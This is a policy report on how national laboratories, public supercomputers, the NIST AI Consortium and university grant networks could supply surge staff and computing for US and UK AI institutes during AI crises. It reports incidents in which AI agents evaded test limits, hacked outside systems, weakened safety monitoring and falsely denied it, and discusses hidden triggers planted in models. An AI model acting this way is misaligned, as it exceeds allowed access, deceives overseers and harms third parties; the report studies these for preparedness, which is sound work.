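# National Laboratories, Public Supercomputers and University Networks as Reserves for Government AI Crises

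## Why would a government AI institute need outside help in a crisis?

Since 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom have each run a small government institute that tests advanced AI. Staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often before release, and tell officials what the models can do and what harm might follow. Most of this work is planned, whereas an AI crisis is an incident that an AI system has caused or made worse and that a government must respond to within days or weeks. In a crisis, an institute might need several times its usual number of specialists, a large block of computing time and a secure building for the people and computers.

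An organisation's surge capacity is the people, computing power and facilities that it does not normally use but can call on at short notice. Governments already pay for national laboratories, research supercomputers and university groups that depend on public grants, any of which might provide this capacity.

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the US national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, but private contractors run nearly all of them and employ the scientists. Most are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run bodies that do long-term research for a US agency. The policy institute RAND and the non-profit engineering organisation MITRE also operate FFRDCs. In late 2025, the legal research institute LawAI studied how Washington could bring in AI experts quickly. In the resulting paper, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, it judged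 FFRDCs easier to mobilise than most outside bodies because they have standing ties with agencies and staff with clearances (government permission to see classified information).

### The two institutes

The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in the second half of 2026. LawAI put its staff at slightly over 20 in late 2025, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. That number may have risen or fallen since. NIST's recruitment material still describes the center's teams as small, and NIST hires only US citizens for them.

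Congress gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund and estimates a working budget of about $15 million. It also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty people and leave nothing for computing.

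The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for the center for 2027. IFP thinks the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's own 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to it. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, so its figure deserves some caution, but Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill that would establish the center in law, proposed a similar amount. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise the bill's $20 million a year to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the job would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 with both limits in place.

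Besides its money problems, CAISSI has lacked stable leadership. The administration appointed a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It is also unclear who oversees the center. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials around April to co-manage the center, and by October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House to work under them. In November, ABC News described an informal arrangement under which CAISSI officials report to a White House office.

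Meanwhile, other agencies have taken over some AI testing. In June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the center. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports of an order to stop publishing test results and asked two White House advisers to allow publication where possible. In November the center was still not publishing anything.

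Some of the people the Associated Press spoke to think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and funding, and they may be right. But at the end of 2026, a laboratory director with a team to offer could not easily tell who could request help on the government's behalf.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is better resourced. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The Associated Press estimates CAISSI's allocation at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October.

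Even so, UK AISI's staff are spread across at least seven research areas, including AI-assisted hacking, the strength of safety features, and whether models can copy themselves or manipulate people. An even split would leave about fifteen technical people for each. On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain. They also see "significant limitations" in current safety methods, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

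### The incidents of 2026

Events of the past year, most of which involved agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves), give some idea of how much work such an institute could face. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. If CAISSI had opened an inquiry into each, it could have assigned about one person per case.

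In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by passing messages through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The chair of a parliamentary committee questioned the UK's AI minister about the incident in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In Washington, FedScoop quoted Obernolte as saying that it underlined the urgency of the center's mission. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

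Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the Australian government heard of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident unacceptable. A three-month delay can hamper an investigation, because computer systems often overwrite their records on a schedule and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

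Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

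There is no public sign that any of these incidents overwhelmed a government institute. But they show that such events can come in clusters, that they cross borders, and that the developer may be the first to know and the main source on what happened. Anthropic's account of its four cases may well be correct, but a government that wanted to check it would have had to redo much of the analysis for all four at once. The wider workload is growing too. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One target that month was the UK's work and pensions ministry.

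### What an investigation involves

Forensic analysis of a model means finding out after an incident what the model did, why it did it and whether it could do so again. LawAI worked through seven imagined crises to see what AI specialists would do in each, and sorted the skills they would need into eight groups. The scenarios are illustrative and LawAI assigns them no probabilities, but together with the real incidents they give a fairly concrete picture of the work. It consists of six jobs, which overlap in practice.

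- Securing the logs, the automatic records of what a system received, produced and did. After the Medicare breach, this would have meant copying the portal's access records and the agent's own transcript before anyone deleted them.
- Reconstructing what happened. In one LawAI scenario a military warning system raises threat levels without cause, and specialists must work out whether an enemy fed it false data, someone tampered with it, or the model itself had drifted during months of learning on live data.
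- Reproducing the behaviour under controlled conditions. Investigators of the Claude intrusions could rebuild the test with a sealed imitation of the internet and see how often the model again ignores signs that its targets are real.
- Examining the model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. LawAI imagines a defensive AI on the power grid that ignores certain attacks because a foreign state has planted a hidden trigger in it. Specialists would search its internal workings for that trigger, since its outward behaviour looks normal most of the time.
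- Judging whether it could happen again, in the same model or in others. When a drug company's agent in another scenario tries to have a poison made, the next question is how many other companies run agents with the same fault.
- Advising on containment. The grid operators in LawAI's example can leave the suspect system running, and perhaps help the attacker, or fall back on older separate systems and lose their view of the whole network in the middle of an attack. They need a technical opinion within hours.

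Containment is the most urgent task. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that it may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Containment is also the riskiest task for an investigator to do alone, because a bad recommendation could cut off a hospital's electricity.

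### People, access, computing and authority

Outside scientists can do these jobs only if four things are available at the same time: skilled people, access to the model, computing power to run it, and legal authority to investigate and act. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another.

Access to a model's weights matters because whoever holds them can run the model, alter it and study it from the inside. Someone with an ordinary customer account can only send questions and read the answers, which may be enough to reproduce a behaviour but is seldom enough to explain it. Governments do not always have even customer access. IFP found that CISA, which is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it, although the model could carry out large cyber-attacks with little human help.

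Computing is a bigger worry in a crisis than in ordinary times. IFP would budget only 8% as much for computing as for staff and overheads, or under $6 million a year even in the $84 million version of the center. That may be enough for scheduled tests, but it leaves little spare capacity for a team that must rerun a frontier model thousands of times in a week while the usual testing continues.

A government AI institute's weakest point, at least in the UK, is its authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that UK AISI is not a regulator and works by voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial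 Intelligence* (2026), a minister likewise says that the institute gets information through its close collaboration with developers. In the United States, President Trump asked leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

National laboratories and universities can lend people, and laboratories and supercomputing centres can lend machines, but none of them can grant the right to see a private company's model. That right has to come from a law, an agreement or the company's goodwill, preferably before the crisis. LawAI's scenarios give this problem little attention. In one, the Defense Department obtains legal orders to shut off a model, and specialists then work with the company, which hands over weights and logs. A company facing lawsuits and a falling share price might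 be less cooperative.

### Reserve or permanent staff?

LawAI argues against relying on permanent hiring to make up for the institutes' small size, first because of cost. Three hundred specialists at IFP's figure of $350,000 each would cost $105 million a year, over ten times what Congress gives CAISI, and in most months most of them would have no emergency to work on. That figure is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, which is still below market pay. IFP notes that senior researchers would need special arrangements to be paid more. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a related difficulty in London, where rigid promotion structures frustrate technical staff.

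LawAI's other main reason is that expertise quickly goes out of date. The people who best understand a new model are usually those working on similar models, mostly in companies, and the skills needed change from quarter to quarter. A team hired for this year's problem may therefore be the wrong one a year later. For this reason, LawAI prefers that governments keep outside experts on call, ideally in a standing reserve corps.

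The opposing case is that a reserve is useless without a permanent core to direct it. Somebody has to notice the incident, decide that it is serious, call in the reserve, split the problem into tasks, brief the newcomers and judge their answers. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and a reserve cannot write them after the event. LawAI accepts much of this argument. Its interviewees thought that project management and leadership may need established staff, because people on short assignments struggle in those roles, and that specialists from different fields usually take longer to develop a common technical language than a crisis lasts. IFP goes further and calls borrowed staff a piecemeal solution, insufficient even for a minimal version of the center. It points to the days after the Mythos release, when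 the White House had to assemble an interagency task force in a hurry.

LawAI would keep permanent staff, and IFP's larger center would still buy in outside expertise. They differ over where to spend additional money, and for the United States the case for spending it on permanent staff seems stronger at present. UK AISI has enough technical staff to absorb a few dozen visitors and give them useful work. If three hundred laboratory scientists were sent to CAISSI, which has about twenty people, each staff member would have to brief, supervise and check about fifteen newcomers, under an acting director who has another job.

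## What AI work do the US national laboratories already do?

CAISI could not supervise three hundred visitors, but the national laboratories have their own managers, buildings and large computers. Their staff already test AI models for dangers, mainly those involving weapons and the electricity grid. This testing is a small part of their AI work, and most of the rest is scientific research.

### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

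DOE has 17 laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE. They have classified facilities and, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Horizon, which runs fellowships that place specialists in federal offices, considers them possible sites for classified testing of AI models.

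Most of the other fourteen are science or energy laboratories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne near Chicago run two of the world's largest supercomputers, while Fermilab and SLAC run particle accelerators. The think tank SCSP counts over 40,000 scientists at the 17 laboratories, or roughly two thousand for every employee of CAISSI. That total includes people who study reactor fuel and particle beams, so it is a poor estimate of how many could investigate a language model.

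The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) states that the department ran the world's three fastest supercomputers as of September 2025. The strategy lists national emergencies among the uses of the department's largest machines.

### The TRAINS taskforce

Ten laboratories joined the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) when CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, founded it in November 2024. The Defense Department, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health also joined. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members were to lend expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

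Its members get access to commercial models through CAISI's agreements with developers. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Some agreements also waive a company's terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers from breaking through a model's safeguards, according to slides from March (NIST, 2026).

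This access would be valuable in a crisis because nobody would have to negotiate it from scratch. However, few laboratory staff seem to be involved. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory joined, PNNL (2024) named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who led a subcommittee on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Both had other jobs. If the other nine laboratories each named two people, the total would be about twenty. They can presumably ask colleagues for help, but that is different from having a team on standby.

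Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the TRAINS taskforce works. According to NIST, one of its goals is to pass findings to national security officials for use in their own missions. It has no similar goal of publishing them. A laboratory may have helped test dozens of models through TRAINS, or hardly any. On the public evidence, the taskforce is closer to a list of contacts with a way to access the models than to a reserve.

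### Tests for nuclear risk

CAISI's own national security tests cover cyber, chemical and biological abilities. DOE has handled nuclear risk because a tester has to know how to build a bomb to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and very few people outside the weapons laboratories are allowed to know.

In a national security memorandum in October 2024, President Biden formally gave DOE the job of testing, through the NNSA, whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. A year later, DOE reported that it had built its own AI models for work against the spread of nuclear weapons. It called them critical for assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' proprietary models, but gave no results and did not name the companies.

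The tests now have a weaker formal basis. President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text gives DOE several AI tasks but does not repeat the instruction to test models for nuclear risk. That instruction may be in the classified annex that Trump ordered at the same time, and DOE may well continue the tests under its general powers. TRAINS also has a weaker formal basis, because NIST had presented it as a way to carry out Biden's memorandum.

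### Livermore's testbeds and the others

Livermore's two new test platforms come closest to the work that an AI crisis would require. The laboratory built them with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) for AI in the energy sector.

The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026. A utility or software supplier uploads a model and runs a set of attacks on it (CESER, 2026). The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it performs when something else has failed or an attacker has gained access. Users can compare several models to see which is most robust and by how much.

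Stormbreaker followed in July. It tests language models and agents in simulated power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Conventional tests give different models the same fixed set of problems. That makes for fair comparisons, but the behaviour of an agent also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the system it is working in. CESER (2026) describes two methods for dealing with this:

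- In configuration transfer, testers change one component at a time, such as the prompt or a tool, and measure what difference it makes.
- In limit discovery, they make a task harder and harder until the model fails.

An investigator would use much the same methods to reproduce an incident. If an agent at a grid operator wrongly opened circuit breakers, a Stormbreaker team could rebuild the situation, then remove the agent's tools or reword its instructions one by one until the fault disappeared. These methods would help less in LawAI's scenario of a hidden trigger, because the testers would have to guess which input triggered the behavior.

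Both platforms are recent, and CESER's announcements contain no test results. Mjölnir's users upload their own models, but a utility that rents a frontier model over the internet has no copy to upload. In a crisis, the model's developer would have to provide one.

DOE also has AI testbeds at seven laboratories. Most of the machines listed in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* let researchers try out new hardware, including chips modelled on the brain, though teams use some for red-teaming. The machines range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. DOE has made testbeds available to several other agencies, and some of the machines can hold classified data, which few university computers can.

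### Who leads government testing since June 2026?

Until the summer of 2026, CAISI was the obvious body for a laboratory to work with. The commerce secretary had made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government, and it chaired TRAINS. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the three agencies sixty days to develop a benchmark, a standard test of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, the agency for electronic spying and cybersecurity, then decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The three agencies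 must consult several bodies, including NIST, CAISI's parent. The order does not mention DOE.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Congressional Research Service had already noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order provides no new money and leaves it unclear which organisations should do the technical work.

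The order has limited relevance to a crisis because it covers only cyber abilities and access before release. It would not cover a model that could help to make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking. An incident may also well involve a model that millions of people already use, though CAISI's agreements do provide for assessment after release. And a benchmark of hacking skill shows how much damage a model could do, but not why an agent ignored its instructions, which was unclear in several of this year's incidents.

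DOE received its tasks three days later, in NSPM-11. The energy secretary is to help to:

- plan secure computing facilities for national security agencies, along with an AI test range if Congress provides the money
- form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff
- set up exchanges through which agencies can share data and models
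- apply the department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to national security.

These tasks would better equip the laboratories for a crisis but would not require them to respond to one. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions as well as attacks, but the public text never uses the term again and assigns the work to nobody. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", announced in October, is not obviously responsible for it either. Its purpose, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI.

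CAISSI has kept some of its work. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Horizon thinks some of the work could plausibly go to the laboratories if the center's role in testing shrinks, because they have a large scientific staff and have tested models before. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested DOE as one agency that could run tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Kratsios is also one of the two White House officials due to oversee senior CAISSI staff, according to Reuters, and he jointly leads the computing plan. He may therefore be better placed than anyone to get the center and the laboratories to work together.

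In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as independent assessors, arguing that they have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on developers for money. Most national laboratories are FFRDCs, but Liu's four examples, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a MITRE center, are all outside the Department of Energy and already work under Defense Department contracts. The national laboratories are also becoming close partners of the companies whose models they would be assessing, a problem Liu does not discuss.

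### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. DOE leads the mission under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, and the goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). More than a dozen agencies now take part.

The Genesis Mission's funding is large by the standards of AI testing. DOE awarded $320 million in the mission's first weeks, mostly to laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It funded 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Twelve larger projects selected in October will share $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). That is about $13 million each,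 more than Congress gives CAISI for a year, though the projects may last more than a year.

Eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium that DOE set up in February, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. DOE also required applicants for its large team grants to have a private-sector partner.

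Some of this work also builds a reserve. Laboratory scientists who use frontier models every day learn how the models fail and get to know engineers at the developers they could call in an emergency. DOE is also spending $96 million on early-career researchers and starting a graduate fellowship, which should increase the supply of researchers in a few years. The weapons laboratories' classified computing is improving too. In June, NNSA opened a cloud service with Amazon that can hold secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026).

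But Genesis also occupies the people an investigator would want to borrow. Los Alamos and Sandia alone lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). The NNSA has used AI under the programme to design and build an experimental flight vehicle much faster than usual (NNSA, 2026). A laboratory director asked to release a dozen AI specialists for a month would have to delay work of this kind, which the White House is watching closely. Computing capacity may be just as scarce. Gil himself has spoken of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

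Genesis will probably make the staff needed in an AI crisis less available over the next year or two. It funds scientific results, and project leaders gain nothing by keeping staff free for an emergency. DOE could change that at little cost by making its awards require projects to release staff in an emergency, since the people and equipment would already be in place.

The partnerships are also relevant to Liu's argument for independent assessors. If an OpenAI model caused an incident, laboratory staff might have to report on a company whose tools and credits they used in their own projects. Even if they reported honestly, the company's critics would have reason to doubt them, as would its competitors if the report was favourable.

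### Security and the case for closer partnership

In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a paper from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jacob Wentz raises three main concerns about AI companies and weapons laboratories sharing systems.

The first risk is that every new partner gives an attacker another way in. The laboratories keep nuclear weapons data on networks with no outside connection, but much of the surrounding work is done on more open systems, where an intruder looking for a company's secrets could also learn about nuclear matters. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

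Wentz also expects foreign states to want unreleased model weights, because stealing them is a quick way to catch up. His third concern is that American officials might mistake an attempt to steal commercial secrets for reconnaissance of nuclear systems, and retaliate much more strongly than the theft deserved. He gives no example of such a mistake, and acknowledges that fear of such retaliation could deter some attackers. The evidence for his first two concerns is firmer.

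Wentz nevertheless favours partnership between the laboratories and AI companies. The laboratories have decades of scientific data and can produce more by simulation, which developers need as they run short of good training material. In return, the laboratories can try out frontier models on machines built for national security work. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers. To reduce the risks, Wentz recommends strict identity checks for shared data, keeping the most sensitive material inside the laboratories, and giving AI companies the federal protection that power grids and banks receive.

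These risks would be greater in an AI crisis, because staff would be moving a valuable model in a hurry, with visitors in the building. But an isolated network is a good place for a model that breaks into other systems. The configuration error behind Anthropic's four incidents would be much harder to make in a building without an internet connection. Both are reasons to agree on the arrangements early. A laboratory that has practised receiving a company's model is less likely to lose it than one receiving a model for the first time in an emergency.

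### What the laboratories know well and what they rarely do

The laboratories are strongest when an AI incident involves subjects they studied long before language models existed. They can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work and how an attack on a power station's controls would unfold, and they know how to run very large computations without leaking secret data. Few other organizations have all of this knowledge, which could be decisive in a crisis involving a weapon.

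The laboratories have much less experience of making frontier models, including post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and act as an agent. The Department of Energy (DOE) has planned to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems since at least 2024, when *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the plan. Congress has since provided $150 million for the laboratories to develop new models with industry, according to CSIS. OpenAI alone has promised more than that to Genesis. In its strategy, DOE admits that it has used AI mainly in specialised scientific applications, and that older computer systems and restrictions on data hold it back.

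In LawAI's scenario, a drug company's AI agent tries to have a poison made. A Livermore chemist could probably determine within hours whether the poison would work and how dangerous it was. But finding out why the agent tried to have it made, and whether agents at other companies would do the same, would require people who know how the developer trained the model. Nearly all of those people now work for the developer or its competitors.

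## Which research consortia and grant networks could be called on?

Some of the people who understand how frontier models go wrong work outside AI developers, at universities, non-profit testing groups and small security companies. Many of their employers already have an agreement with CAISI or its parent agency, or a grant from UK AISI. In a crisis these ties could save time, because officials would know whom to call and would have finished some of the paperwork. How much time they save depends on what the experts have agreed to do.

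### The NIST AI Consortium

The largest network is the NIST AI Consortium, through which companies, universities and non-profits help NIST develop ways to measure AI. It started in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members, and in March 2026 NIST counted more than 290. In May, NIST renamed it and refocused it on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. The member list NIST updated in October has only about 190 entries.

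Those entries include all the best-known American developers and about forty universities. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three small organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, are also members. Other members include Citigroup, the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids, the New York Public Library and the National Retail Federation.

NIST has not explained why the list shrank. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their agreement, and perhaps many have not. NIST had sent out the drafts by the end of July. If unsigned amendments are the reason, about a third of the members did not sign a routine document in nearly three months. People hurry more in an emergency, but there is no better public evidence of how quickly the members respond.

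The consortium has six task groups. Four work on draft standards, documentation templates, risk assessment and evaluation methods. A fifth works with IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, on weaknesses of language models such as leaking sensitive information. The sixth shares methods for testing chemical and biological risks. Members of the last two might know things an investigator needs, but none of the six groups is responsible for responding to incidents.

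It is hard to tell which members are active. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since it was founded.

### What members have agreed to do

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal body and an outside partner. Its terms suit joint research better than an emergency. Under federal law, an agency can use a CRADA to share staff, equipment and buildings with its partner, but not to pay it. A university that sent ten researchers to Washington for a month would have to cover the cost itself unless the government found another way to pay. The law also lets agencies keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, and the partners can agree in advance who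 may use any inventions.

NIST expects members to contribute expertise in at least one area, such as security vulnerabilities or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). It also expects them to offer models, data or products, infrastructure support, and workshop space. In its public guidance, NIST mentions no duty to help in an emergency, no deadline for answering a request and no minimum number of hours. Organisations can apply to join at any time, but NIST expects to review applications only about twice a year.

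The consortium's rule on who can take part could slow a response. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, an organisation's CRADA must name everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly, and a new person cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment. If investigators suspected a hidden trigger in a model and Berkeley's best specialist was not named in its agreement, that specialist would have to wait for an amendment. NIST could sign a separate agreement with the university, but then Berkeley's membership would have saved little time.

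The consortium could include something closer to a reserve. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, mentions separate groups for national security research. NIST alone would decide who could join, and would later set the requirements for classified work. It could use such a group to bring together the few members with the right skills and agree with them on the terms of emergency help. There is no public sign that it has done so.

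### How many members could send people?

The rough calculation below starts from the October list. The first two reductions come from counting the names, while the later fractions are assumptions that nobody has measured.

| Step | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | Count | 190 organisations |
| Remove three duplicate entries and one federal agency | Count | 186 organisations |
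| Remove law firms, trade associations, advocacy groups, policy institutes and similar bodies | Rough count of 40; assumption that none has technical staff to lend | 146 organisations |
| Keep members with staff who could investigate a frontier model | Assumption: one in five | 29 organisations |
| Keep members that could release someone within a week | Assumption: one in three | 10 organisations |
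| People sent | Assumption: three from each | 30 people |

One in five seems reasonable because most of the 146 are banks, manufacturers, health companies and software firms. Their engineers may use AI models every day without having to find out why one misbehaved. The one in three is more of a guess. The 29 organisations would include the frontier developers, which would probably be busy checking their own models and could not credibly investigate a competitor's.

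Thirty people would more than double the staff that CAISSI had in late 2025. But if both fractions were half as large, only two organisations would send anyone, for a total of about seven people, and if both were twice as large, the total would be nearly 120. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to the size of the reserve.

NIST could fairly easily replace some of these guesses with facts by asking applicants how many people they could release in an emergency, and for how long. It already asks what expertise they will bring and who will regularly take part, though applicants may type "UNKNOWN" if they have not chosen a team.

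### CAISSI's own agreements

CAISI has closer ties with a smaller group. In March, NIST listed cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and data agreements with METR, RAND, Scale AI, CSIS, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. These agreements give the center private benchmarks and data on how AI is spreading, and let it share benchmarks it has improved.

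They do not appear to include the access to unreleased models that developers give the center, so a METR researcher might need a developer's permission before starting work.

CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI gives some idea of how such an agreement works. The two announced their CRADA in February 2025, and twenty months later Scale published the chemistry test, DualChem, on a subject the government had chosen. The test contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale has run it on roughly 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

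Twenty months is a poor estimate of how long Scale would take in a crisis, because experts had to write the benchmark's questions and others with doctorates reviewed them. The finished benchmark could still save time. If a company's agent tried to have a poison made, investigators could compare its model's behaviour with the results for about 30 other models, and might quickly learn whether the fault was common.

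NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a narrower agreement, for joint research with a non-profit on testing AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test itself confidential. If the methods work well enough, a developer might let outsiders test a model without handing over its weights. The agreement covers research into these methods but does not require anyone to provide them during an incident.

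### University affiliated research centers

The US Defense Department can call on some university experts more readily, through the university affiliated research centers (UARCs) it sponsors. These centers do specialised work for the government over many years, and the department can hire them without a competition. Two examples are the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins and the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland. Both universities belong to the NIST consortium.

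A computer science department is mostly professors and students with their own research to finish, while a UARC has full-time staff who are used to working on a government client's problem, many of them with clearances. A few UARC teams might be more useful in the first week than all forty universities on NIST's list. But CAISI would have to go through the Defense Department, which would want the same people if the incident involved a military system.

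### UK AISI's grants

UK AISI has built much of its outside network by funding research. Its systemic safety programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, chosen from over 300 applications, for work on the risks of AI in infrastructure and public life. Most recipients are at British universities, with a few partners in Canada and Australia. Judging by the project titles in AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, about a third of the projects are about how models or agents behave, such as when they operate a computer or cooperate with one another. Other projects concern judges' decisions, investment strategies and wearable devices.

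Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham is the most directly relevant to an AI crisis, because it is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. Macrae could help UK AISI plan an inquiry, even if others had to examine the model.

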